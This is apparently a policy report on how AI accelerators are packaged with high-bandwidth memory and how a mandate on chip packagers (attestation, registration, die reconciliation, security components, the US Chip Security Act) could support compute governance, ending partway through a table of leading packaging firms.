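# Outsourced chip packagers and the reach of a packaging mandate for AI accelerators

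## How AI accelerators are packaged and why a rule might apply there

Packaging is the stage of chipmaking that turns bare silicon into a part that a server maker can mount on a circuit board. A chip factory, or foundry, builds many copies of one design on a round silicon wafer. Each copy, once cut from the wafer, is called a die. Packaging an ordinary chip means little more than putting the die in a protective case and adding electrical contacts. For AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, packagers must also join one or more large processor dies (logic dies) to several stacks of memory, so closely that they work as one part.

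That memory is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, describes each unit as a stack of memory dies on a logic base, linked by through-silicon vias, short vertical conductors through the silicon. The logic dies and the HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a densely wired layer that carries signals between them. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced logic dies, calls its method CoWoS, for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) divides CoWoS into two processes. The chip-on-wafer step (CoW) bonds the dies to the interposer. The on-substrate step (oS) then bonds the interposer to the package substrate, the base that connects the part to its circuit board. "CoWoS-class packaging" also covers comparable methods from other firms that can join large logic dies to HBM.

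### From finished wafer to tested part

The finished wafer goes first to a tester. Fine needles touch the contact pads of each die while the machine sends in signals and compares the responses with the expected ones. The test identifies the "known good" dies before any are joined in a package, because one bad die would waste the expensive memory bonded next to it. The foundry can run this test itself or send the wafers to an outside firm. Either way, the testing plant learns how large the dies are and how many work, but it can tell little from the pass and fail results about what the chip is for.

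A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into dies. Die area is easy to measure and useful to a regulator because it helps estimate how many transistors a die contains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US export-control rule, multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter. A 500-square-millimeter die on a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimeter would count as 50 billion. The estimate may be well above the true number, so a result below a legal threshold is safe to rely on, while a result just above it calls for a closer look at the design's layout file. A packager can measure the area itself but has to ask about the process, which the foundry knows directly.

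Meanwhile, a foundry makes the interposer. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the process for CoWoS-S, the version with a silicon interposer. The foundry patterns a blank wafer with lithography and etches deep holes partway through it. It lines the holes with insulation and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias. It then builds up layers of copper wiring and adds tiny copper pillars capped with solder. The interposer contains no transistors, but making it resembles ordinary wafer fabrication and needs much of the same equipment.

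At the chip-on-wafer step, the packager spreads flux on the interposer wafer, and a machine called a flip-chip bonder places the logic dies and HBM stacks face down on their pads. A reflow oven then melts the solder to join them to the interposer. The packager fills the gaps under the dies with resin, molds more resin around the dies and polishes the top. It then turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometers, until the vias show on the back.

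A plant can learn more about the chip during packaging than at any earlier stage. AnandTech's *3DFabric* notes that the logic die, memory and interposer can all come from different companies, and the packaging plant may be the first to hold all of them. Its staff can count the logic dies, see whether HBM is present and add up the estimated transistors in the package. Close inspection is already routine, and TSMC advertises that its packaging plants use automated image recognition to guard against defects. However, staff cannot readily determine the chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that contracts may bar even a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from such a file anyway.

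The on-substrate step is easier. The packager puts larger solder bumps on the back of the interposer, cuts the wafer into individual assemblies and bonds each one to its substrate with another flip-chip machine. A different company may do this work. It could measure the assembly, but it would rely on the previous plant's records for the process used to make the logic dies and the origin of the memory.

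Final test is the first time anyone powers up the complete part. The tester runs the logic at operating speed, exercises the links to the HBM and sorts the parts that pass into grades. This is the best opportunity to observe what the accelerator can do, and the last before the part ships to a server maker. But the chip's designer usually supplies the test program, so a plant that only runs it may be unable to interpret the results.

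Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that an accelerator's logic dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before it ships and go through CoWoS packaging roughly 8 weeks before. This leaves some weeks in which finished dies can change hands or cross borders before they are made into accelerators.

### Why a bare logic die makes a poor accelerator

An accelerator does arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. Large AI models make this worse because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves the problem by sending data over many more lines at once. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, while a conventional memory chip has a few dozen at most, and an accelerator typically uses several stacks. SemiWiki, a semiconductor trade site, calls the wiring density of a silicon interposer critical for the HBM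 interface because the interposer has to carry all of these lines.

Ordinary packages have much less dense wiring than advanced ones. ASE, a large Taiwanese packaging company, puts the wiring density of one of its advanced methods at about 50 times that of traditional flip-chip packaging, according to TrendForce. ASE has an interest in promoting its own method, but the gap would be large even if the figure were considerably exaggerated.

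A packager could still mount the logic die alone on a plain substrate and put conventional memory elsewhere on the circuit board, as in gaming graphics cards. But a die designed for HBM has circuits that work only with HBM, so the designer would have to change the die first, and the redesigned chip would spend much of its time waiting for data. Accelerator dies are therefore of little use to anyone without access to CoWoS-class packaging.

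The silicon interposer itself is less essential than the dense wiring it provides. TSMC sells two other versions of CoWoS. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives the silicon version a maximum interposer size of about 2,700 square millimeters, or 3.3 times the largest area that a lithography machine exposes in one shot. For anything larger it recommends CoWoS-R, whose interposer consists of polymer and copper wiring, or CoWoS-L, which embeds small pieces of silicon only where the wiring must be densest. Other firms have further alternatives:

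- Bridges: Intel's EMIB places a small silicon bridge inside the package substrate and does without a full-size interposer.
- Fan-out: ASE's FOCoS connects processors and memory through stacked layers of fine wiring that spread beyond the edges of the dies.
- Panel-level packaging: the packager works on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers, and I-Connect007's *Too Important to Ignore* expects TSMC's version, CoPoS, to reach volume production around 2029.

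Packaging methods vary enough that a rule covering "chips on a silicon interposer" would already miss CoWoS-R, EMIB and FOCoS. A rule covering any package that combines advanced logic with HBM would hold up better as the methods change.

### What makes this stage attractive to a regulator

Accelerators account for nearly all CoWoS production but only a small part of advanced logic production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. A rule at the foundry would have to separate accelerators from a much larger flow of other products, such as phone processors, while nearly everything on a CoWoS line is an accelerator. The estimate relies on outside benchmarks of TSMC's capacity, which TSMC does not publish, and provides little information about accelerators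 that other firms package.

Packaging can also change a chip's legal status. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes how a customer could use this to get around the controls. At the time, a foundry was supposed to treat a part with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as suspicious. A customer could order a die just under that count, then hire an outside packager to build it into a product that exceeds the legal performance limits. Checks at the foundry alone cannot fully deal with this, because the controlled product does not exist until the die is packaged elsewhere.

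### Who does the packaging

Three sorts of company package chips, and the differences between them affect how a rule would reach them.

Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE and Amkor, package and test chips for other companies. CSIS's *CHIPS+ and Semiconductor Packaging* cites an industry database that listed 373 OSAT facilities worldwide in 2021, including 111 in China and 107 in Taiwan. That count is old and includes plants that package the simplest chips, so it shows how widespread the trade is but not how many plants could finish an accelerator.

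Some foundries, most notably TSMC, make the logic dies and also do the CoWoS packaging. Patel and colleagues say this arrangement is common because a leading foundry can make its own interposers and already has the logic dies. They reported in 2023 that OSATs such as ASE and Amkor had to buy the interposer or bridge from a foundry such as UMC. An OSAT that looks independent of TSMC may therefore still depend on a foundry, which a regulator could also contact.

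Integrated device manufacturers, such as Intel, design, manufacture and package their own processors. The category is becoming less distinct because Intel now also offers its EMIB packaging technology to outside customers. TrendForce reports that Intel is preparing high-volume production of a newer version, EMIB-T, for customers' products in 2027.

US law blurs the categories further because the Commerce Department's list of approved OSATs includes TSMC, Intel and Samsung. "Packager" is the safer word for any company that packages chips. A mandate written only for OSATs in the everyday sense would leave out TSMC, the largest supplier of this kind of packaging.

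### The packaging mandate and its coverage problem

A packaging mandate requires packagers of covered chips to check, record or add something before each chip leaves the plant. The duty might be as light as reporting how many accelerators the plant finished, or as heavy as fitting a security component. An enrolled packager is one that has accepted these duties and may lawfully handle covered chips.

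A packaging mandate fails to cover any chip packaged by a firm outside the scheme. Other controls, such as export licenses for the HBM, may still catch that chip.

Market share is a poor guide to how serious a gap in enrollment is. Suppose enrolled packagers finish 95 of every 100 accelerators. The mandate reaches 95 percent of production only if customers choose packagers without regard to enrollment. The customers who most want to avoid the mandate will take their dies to unenrolled packagers, which will then have a reason to expand. A small gap may be tolerable if the aim is a rough count of the world's accelerators, but it is much less tolerable if the aim is to keep unmonitored accelerators away from a determined government.

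Proposals for hardware security tend to need full coverage without explaining how to get it. A report from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2024), sketches a hardened security module for all high-performance data center AI chips. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a tamper-resistant processor attached to the accelerator enforces agreed rules, but it leaves the security of the assembly chain, including detecting fabs and tracing components, out of scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more explicit about the need for coverage. It concludes that chips that lock themselves unless their owner complies with an agreement give assurance only after someone has tracked down the chip fabrication plants, and perhaps older computing clusters too. By the same logic, if the lock is added during packaging, someone must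 also track down the packaging plants.

No government has adopted a full packaging mandate, and the more ambitious proposals depend on technology that is not ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found international schemes still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Checks and records, however, need little beyond what a packaging plant can already measure.

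Existing law contains only partial versions of a packaging mandate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule presumes that an advanced logic chip exported by a foundry or outsourced packager is a controlled data center chip. One way to overcome the presumption is for an approved packager to state that the finished package falls below a transistor threshold. The rule gives packagers a formal role in attesting to what they package, but does not require them to add anything to the chip. It is also part of US export law, not an agreement that other countries have joined.

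The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. An exporter could take some of these measures long after the chip had left the packaging plant.

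## Choosing what packagers must do and at which step

A packaging mandate could require packagers to do four things, from least to most demanding: attest to what is in the package, give each package a registered identity and report it, refuse dies of unknown origin, and fit a security component. This list is an original sketch, as are the later bookkeeping example and choice of step, and none of them comes from a statute or published plan.

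Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call accelerators a natural place to attach guarantees about AI development, because developers need so many of them and the supply chain is highly concentrated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the checking into two jobs, confirming that declared computing is what its owner says it is and confirming that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Packaging records mostly help with the second, since an inspector can only notice that chips are missing if someone has already counted them.

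### Attesting to the contents

An attestation is a signed statement of how many logic dies a finished package holds, how large they are, which process made them and whether HBM sits beside them. Of these facts, only the process has to come from the foundry. US export rules already rely on such statements for transistor counts.

The clerical burden is small because plants already inspect their packages. Liability is a larger burden because someone has to sign, and the signature means little unless there is a penalty for signing falsely.

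An inspector can test an attestation by X-raying or cutting open a few finished packages chosen at random. Extra dies and memory stacks are hard to hide from this kind of inspection. A false statement about the manufacturing process is harder to catch, because the inspector would have to examine the transistors under an electron microscope. Honest mistakes about the process tend to repeat across a whole production run, which makes them easy to find, though perhaps only after thousands of parts have shipped.

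Attestation covers one package at a time, so a designer could split a large accelerator into several packages that each fall below the legal threshold, then wire them together on a circuit board. Every attestation would still be true, although the accelerator would be slower because links between packages carry less data than links inside one. Attestation also doesn't cover who will use the chip.

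### Registering each package

Under the registration duty, the packager gives every finished package a unique identity and reports it to a registry, along with the date and the next recipient. A printed serial number is cheap, but anyone can grind it off. A secret key inside the chip is much better because the chip can use it to prove its identity. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia already supports checking such proofs offline against a lookup table. For an international scheme, they suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that outsiders can check the tables for differences. A packager could contribute by reading each chip's public key at final test and sending it to the registry.

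The packager knows where it is shipping the part but often not who will end up using it, so it should report only the next recipient. A complete trail would need later recipients to report too. The equipment is cheap, and chip designers may object less to its cost than to the disclosure, since a running count of packages shows how many accelerators each designer is about to sell. The registry would have to keep those counts confidential.

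Inspectors can detect cheating when they find a chip with no registry entry or two chips with the same identity. Suppose that 1 percent of the chips in a large data center are unregistered and an inspector checks chips at random. The chance of missing every unregistered chip in *n* checks is about 0.99 to the power *n*, so 300 checks would find at least one about 95 percent of the time. But this assumes that the owner mixed the unregistered chips in with the others. A careful evader would put them in a building that inspectors do not know about, where these checks would not find them.

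Registration is also weak against ordinary smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Most of those chips presumably left the packaging plant lawfully, so their registry entries would have been valid and given no sign of smuggling. An entry becomes useful once an investigator recovers a smuggled chip, because it identifies the first recipient.

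### Reconciling a plant's books

A registry lists only the packages that a plant reports. To find unreported ones, a regulator has to compare what went into the plant with what came out. In a hypothetical plant, each accelerator needs one set of logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The plant begins and ends the quarter with nothing in stock, and all its scrapped parts failed after the memory was attached.

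| | Sets of logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Shipped in finished packages | 9,200 | 73,600 |
| Scrapped under witness | 600 | 4,800 |
| Unexplained | 200 | 1,600 |

The plant cannot account for 2 percent of its dies. The 200 missing sets would be enough for 25 servers with eight accelerators each. Nuclear inspectors make a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium, where a small gap can be innocent because powders and liquids stick in pipes and every measurement has some error. Dies are separate objects that a machine can count, so the unexplained share should be close to zero.

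The memory column shows that memory is missing along with the logic dies, in exactly the ratio that a working accelerator needs. This suggests that someone secretly removed finished packages, although a batch scrapped after bonding with no witness present would leave the same gap. If only logic dies were missing, the most likely explanation might be that someone threw away a tray of rejects before bonding. The regulator should next request the logs of the bonding machines, to see how many dies they placed. Real books would be messier than these, since plants also discard some dies before bonding, and the ledger would have to record the stage at which each part failed.

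Scrap is the easiest entry in a plant's records to falsify. A plant could declare a good package defective, record it as scrap and sell it, so an independent witness has to watch the destruction. The plant could still substitute dummy parts. Checking each reject's identity beforehand and comparing the scrap rate with the plant's history would both help. If a plant that normally loses 3 percent of its dies has just lost 6 percent, the regulator should ask why, even if the witness signed off on the destruction.

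The first line of the ledger also needs an outside source, because a plant that never records a delivery can still have balanced books. If the foundry's records show that it sent 10,300 sets, the true gap is 500. A packaging mandate therefore needs at least a small reporting duty for foundries and HBM makers, even though its main duties fall on packagers.

### Refusing dies of unknown origin

A plant could meet all of these requirements and still package dies for anyone who brought them. Under the refusal duty, the plant could package dies only if the foundry confirmed that it had made them, how many it had made and for whom. The packager should get this confirmation directly from the foundry, since a customer can forge a certificate.

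This duty burdens customers more than the plant. A small chip designer who buys through a broker may lose its production slot while waiting for the foundry to answer. The packager may also lose business to a rival that asks fewer questions, so it has a reason to want that rival enrolled too.

Most cheating shows up as mismatched records. For example, a foundry's records might show 5,000 dies going to one plant while another plant reports packaging them, or an auditor might find dies on the factory floor that no foundry has confirmed. Honest mistakes, such as a mistyped lot number, cause the same mismatches, so the rule needs a quick way to correct them.

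Refusing an order achieves little on its own, because the customer gets the dies back and now knows to try another plant. The packager should therefore report each refusal, with the customer's name and the number of dies, before returning them. Requiring the packager to hold the dies would be stronger, but a private company would need legal authority to keep a customer's property.

A confirmation is only as reliable as the foundry that issues it. A foundry outside the scheme could give a false confirmation, and even an honest foundry can name only the customer on the order, who may be buying for someone else.

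### Fitting a security component

The most developed proposal for a security component is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for ARIA, a British government research funder. A flexHEG combines a guarantee processor that monitors what the accelerator does with a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering.

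The guarantee processor would ideally sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. It monitors the data and instructions that pass in each direction, checks them against a set of rules and signs statements about them with a private key. Processors on many accelerators can combine their findings. A developer could then prove, for example, that it trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the model or even the exact total. The processor can also enforce rules that the chip's owner alone or a group of governments might set. For example, it could require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

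In the strongest arrangement, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data can enter the accelerator. The checker can then treat the accelerator as a black box and does not have to trust its internal design. But the interlock has to keep up with the traffic. Each second, an Nvidia H100 moves about 3 terabytes to and from its HBM, 900 gigabytes over its links to neighboring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network.

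They estimate the burden from the cost of encrypting that traffic, at about 75 operations per byte on a chip capable of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. For the links between neighboring accelerators:

(900 × 10⁹ bytes × 75 operations) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations) ≈ 3 percent

The same calculation gives about 11 percent for all HBM traffic and 0.5 percent for the network connection. An interlock next to the memory would therefore monitor the most traffic but also add the most overhead. Checking the accelerator's arithmetic would add further overhead. A guarantee processor that could repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

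Without the enclosure, an attacker could disconnect the guarantee processor or steal its key. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which may be enough if they visit regularly. A tamper-responsive enclosure has a conductive mesh around it. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a sensing circuit then wipes the secret keys. The circuit can also permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to do that, including antifuses, which are one-time switches in the die that a high voltage sets permanently, and a voltage surge from charged capacitors. A battery keeps the sensors running when the chip has no power. Another design derives the key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so cutting the enclosure destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow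 to stop some attacks.

#### What a packager could install

Packagers could install only part of the security hardware. The guarantee processor could be a chiplet, a small extra die that the packager bonds beside the logic dies and HBM. The packager might also add a chip-scale enclosure, and an attacker would probably need a tool such as a focused ion beam machine to get through it. But accelerators give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so any layer between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well.

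Many of the other options would fall to other companies. Antifuses must be designed into the logic die. Plug-in cards, replacement network cards and sealed server trays are all added after packaging, so a rule requiring them should bind the companies that build boards and servers. Petrie and Aarne like these retrofits because they are faster. They guess that building flexHEG into the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work in earnest.

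They give no firm price, but they guess that developers would accept cost increases of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation and 20 percent with high-level backing. Those figures describe what buyers might tolerate, and the real cost could be higher.

To carry out this duty, the packager has to know which guarantee processor went into which package and load keys without letting its staff copy them. The simplest way to cheat is to leave the component out. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone could divert part of a production run before the guarantee processor is attached, which would be harder if the processor were part of the logic die. If the processor is a separate chiplet, the logic die should not start unless it receives a response from the right chiplet. Otherwise the diverted accelerators would work as well as the others, but without restrictions.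 Reconciliation also helps, because the number of guarantee processors used should match the total number of packages shipped and scrapped.

#### Unsolved security problems

Petrie and Aarne concede that national governments could probably break into the best enclosures now on sale, and they say the cost per device is hard to estimate. An enclosure would do its job if defeating it cost as much as a second accelerator, but not if a trained technician could open it in an hour. When they wrote, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold the only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Those devices protect cryptographic processors, and engineers would have to adapt the technology to the shape and heat of an accelerator.

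Losing the enclosure-derived key disables a tampered chip only if the key unlocks something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked that firmware, an attacker could use it to revive every captured chip.

Governments would also need to trust the component. A country that suspects a hidden backdoor will not put a rival's guarantee processor in its data centers. The flexHEG designers would publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists that comparison as an open research problem. Three processors from different manufacturers could check one another and settle disagreements by majority vote, but each additional supplier gives someone another chance to slip in a processor that sabotages the accelerator.

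Petrie and colleagues say that all relevant parties would have to be satisfied with the monitoring of the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors. That could mean putting foreign inspectors or cameras on a packaging line that its owner treats as a trade secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that technical checks of this kind will remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. A mandate written now should therefore begin with attestation, registration and refusal, and it can reserve a place in the registry for a security component without requiring one.

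### Which step should carry the duties

Different companies may perform the chip-on-wafer step, the on-substrate step and final test for a single accelerator. If a rule required "the packager" to report, each company could assume that another had done so.

The chip-on-wafer step is the best place to require attestation and refusal. At that point the plant has both the loose logic dies and the HBM, and it can still refuse the dies. The work is also harder than the later steps, so fewer companies can do it. But the rule should apply when an advanced logic die and HBM are first joined in one package, rather than name the chip-on-wafer step, because methods such as EMIB don't use it.

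The on-substrate step would be a poor place to start, because more companies can do it and the part they receive is already most of an accelerator, but it is still useful to count assemblies there. Suppose the first plant sends 9,500 joined assemblies to a second company, which records receiving only 9,450. Each plant's own books may balance, and the registry would find the missing 50 only by comparing the number sent with the number received. The second company should also refuse assemblies that have no registry entry.

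During final test, the part has power, so a packager can read the chip's key and check that any security component responds. A mandate that applied only at this step would be easy to avoid, because a buyer could take the untested parts, test them elsewhere and throw away the failures.

The most workable arrangement uses all three steps. The plant that joins the logic and memory opens a record for each part, the plant that mounts the part on its substrate adds to the record, and the final tester closes it by reading the key. The joining plant should be responsible for any record still open after a deadline, perhaps 90 days, which would give it a strong reason to send its work only to other enrolled packagers. But it would sometimes be blamed for parts that a partner lost, so it should be able to clear itself by showing a signed receipt.

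### What the Chip Security Act would ask of packagers

The US Chip Security Act would require very little of packagers, at least in its most recent full wording. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, a bill-tracking page on wtfvote.us. In June, its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to include the measure in the defense bill. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. The text of the defense bill had not appeared as of December 4, so the final wording may differ from the June version.

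That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), attaches its main requirement to the exported product. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a covered chip. Besides audits at the buyer's site, the June text gives as examples periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for and signals that confirm a chip's location, all of which happen after packaging.

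The Act would not direct Commerce to apply the mechanism requirements to a company that fabricates covered chips unless that company also designs them. Huizenga leaves "fabricates" undefined, so it is unclear whether an OSAT that only packages chips would also be exempt. The Act also would not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so it gives little support for requiring flexHEG components.

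Industry has argued mainly about tracking chips after sale. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports an account from Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that Nvidia staff told him they could implement the safeguards, though they put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Checks at a packaging plant need different equipment and involve different companies, so neither statement is evidence about whether those checks are feasible.

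The clause closest to a packaging mandate concerns records. Commerce could keep a register of exported chips and their users, and could demand information for it from anyone involved in a chip's "manufacture", a word that plausibly covers packaging. The department could use this power to collect package identities, but Rehman points out that keeping the register is optional. Another clause has Commerce support research, where necessary, into tracing materials and data through a product's life. The Act does not cover chips that stay in the United States, and it would not require packagers to reconcile the dies they receive with the packages they ship.

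## Identifying the packaging firms, their owners and their plants

A mandate that places duties on packaging plants needs a register of those plants. The easiest starting point is the annual ranking of OSATs by revenue, although it lists companies rather than plants and leaves out packagers such as TSMC. TrendForce's *Top 10 OSAT Companies of 2024 Revealed* (2025) gives each company's revenue, and LaPedus's *ASE, Amkor Top OSAT Rankings But China Gains Ground* adds market shares.

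| Company | Headquarters | 2024 revenue (US$ billion) | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | Taiwan | 18.54 | 44.6% |
| Amkor | United States | 6.32 | 15.2% |
| JCET | China | 5.00 | 12% |
| Tongfu | China | 3.32 | 8% |
| Powertech | Taiwan | 2.28 | 5.5% |
| Huatian (HT-Tech) | China | 2.01 | 4.8% |
| WiseRoad | China | 1.56 | 3.7% |
| Hana Micron | South Korea | 0.92 | 2.2% |
| KYEC | Taiwan | 0.91 | 2.2% |
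| ChipMOS | Taiwan | 0.71 | 1.7% |

These are shares of the ten companies' combined revenue of $41.56 billion, not of the whole market. LaPedus calls them market shares, but they add up to about 100 percent, which would leave nothing for the hundreds of smaller plants.

The top three kept their places in 2025. ASE's revenue grew 12 percent. Amkor's grew 6 percent to $6.7 billion, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026). JCET (2026) reported revenue of RMB 38.87 billion, or about $5.4 billion, up 8.1 percent. Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives JCET about 12 percent of the whole global market in 2025. The 2024 table shows the same percentage for JCET, but not as a share of the whole market.

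Chinese companies gained ground lower in the ranking. DIGITIMES's *China claims five places in 2025 global OSAT top 10* lists five Chinese companies, one more than TrendForce listed for 2024, though the two may define the industry differently. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, estimates for the research firm IDC that companies based in Taiwan and China together hold over 70 percent of the OSAT market.

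### Why revenue is a poor guide

In the last quarter of 2025, 39 percent of ASE's revenue came from electronics manufacturing services, such as assembling circuit boards, rather than packaging, according to TechInsights. TrendForce's figure for 2024 seems to include this business. If the split was similar then, ASE earned about $11.3 billion from packaging, testing and materials, and its share of the top ten's revenue falls from 45 percent to about a third. The growth figures in DIGITIMES's *Global OSAT industry, 2026* imply a world market of about $41.1 billion in 2024, which is slightly less than TrendForce's total for ten companies alone, probably because TrendForce counts ASE's electronics manufacturing services.

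Most packaging revenue comes from ordinary chips. DoNews' *日月光投控：预计先进封测营收 2026 年翻倍增长* reports that ASE earned NT$50.2 billion from advanced packaging in 2025, or 13 percent of its revenue, apparently excluding its electronics business. JCET earned RMB 8.28 billion, about a fifth of its total, from computing products, which include memory as well as processors, according to 中财网's *长电科技AI先进封装爆发 封测龙头高速成长* (2026).

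Revenue growth does not show which companies package accelerators either. 金融界's *中信证券：全球封测厂Q2收入普遍增长约三成 先进封装量产时间表前移* (2026) gives a broker's figures for year-on-year revenue growth in the second quarter of 2026: 36 percent for ASE's packaging and testing business, 33 percent for KYEC, 29 percent for ChipMOS, 28 percent for Powertech and 26 percent for Amkor. These companies do very different work, and even ChipMOS, which mostly handles display chips and ordinary memory, benefited from the AI boom. Newtalk's *矽格、台星科、南茂...台廠封測小巨人出列！* (2026) explains that memory makers moved capacity to HBM and server memory, which made other memory scarce and brought ChipMOS more orders for older kinds of packaging.

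KYEC's growth came mainly from testing. Its revenue rose 45 percent in the first quarter of 2026, helped by longer lead times for AI chip tests, according to ICTbusiness' *Foundry 2.0 Revenue Rises 23 Percent in 1Q26*. A regulator would want KYEC on the register because the company could read a chip's key at final test and close the record. But enrolling KYEC would not stop anyone from joining logic dies to HBM at another plant.

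The more serious problem for a regulator is a company that can package accelerators but is too small to appear in the ranking. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) reports that specialist packaging houses and chiplet startups have joined China's largest OSATs in advanced packaging. SJ Semiconductor, a specialist in Jiangyin, China, sells interposer-based packaging but is missing from TrendForce's table for 2024.

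Taiwan also has many packagers below the top ten. *Charts* (Chen, 2026) tracks 24 listed packaging and testing companies there, only four of which appear in the table. Some of the others may move into accelerator work as the leaders run out of capacity. Newtalk quotes Terry Tsao, who heads the Taiwan office of the industry association SEMI, as saying that the big companies cannot absorb all their orders in the short term, so work is flowing to smaller ones. A register based on last year's leaders could therefore miss plants that recently began this work.

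SEMI sells the closest thing to a world register of these plants. SEMI (2026) counts more than 820 assembly and test plants, of which more than 170 list AI and high-performance computing among their markets. The regulator would need to narrow that list, since a plant on it might only test AI chips or might package network switches for data centers. But a plant that lists only mobile phones today could buy the equipment to package accelerators next year.

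### Packagers outside the OSAT ranking

OSAT rankings leave out chipmakers that package their own products, however large their plants are. These chipmakers ran about a quarter of the 670 plants in the 2024 edition of the database, according to SEMI's *New edition of database tracks 33% more facilities* (2024). TSMC is also missing, because analysts class it as a foundry. The regulator therefore has to add at least four companies to the list by hand.

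TSMC packages most of the world's leading accelerators, including Nvidia's and AMD's. It is based in Hsinchu and has no controlling shareholder. Its advanced packaging plants are in Taiwan, at sites such as Longtan, Zhunan and Taichung, and it has announced plans for more in Arizona. TSMC also makes the logic dies, so a regulator reconciling logic-die counts would be comparing one TSMC department's records with another's. The HBM count is more independent because designers such as Nvidia usually buy the stacks from memory makers and have them delivered to TSMC.

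Samsung lacks even that outside check, because it can make the logic dies, the HBM and the interposer, then package them at its own plants in South Korea. The regulator would have to send inspectors or require Samsung to keep separate records for its memory, foundry and packaging divisions. Samsung also has a packaging plant in Suzhou, China, that mostly handles memory.

Zeng lists Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU among the accelerators Samsung has won orders to make. Groq's designs have kept data in memory on the logic die instead of in HBM. A register limited to plants that handle HBM could therefore miss a few accelerators, and regulators would need a separate test based on the logic die to cover them.

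Intel, based in California, has no controlling shareholder, although the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in 2025. It packages chips in New Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and China, among other places. Most of these chips are Intel's own processors, but the company now also sells packaging to outside customers. The register should treat each Intel plant separately, because a plant that packages laptop processors may have no equipment for joining HBM to a logic die.

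UMC, another Hsinchu foundry, makes interposers for other packagers but usually does not finish the accelerator. A regulator could list it as an interposer supplier with a reporting duty, then compare the number of interposers it delivers with the number of finished packages that a plant reports.

### Profiles of the leading OSATs

The table below covers the six largest OSATs. It lists the largest or controlling shareholder as the owner, and the customers that matter most for accelerators or other processors.

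| Company and headquarters | Owner | Countries with main plants | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE, Kaohsiung, Taiwan | Founding Chang family, without a majority | Taiwan, Malaysia, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, China | Nvidia, Marvell |
| Amkor, Tempe, United States | Founding Kim family, with about half the shares | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, China, Portugal | Apple, Nvidia |
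| JCET, Jiangyin, China | China Resources, a state-owned conglomerate | China, South Korea, Singapore | Chinese and foreign chip designers |
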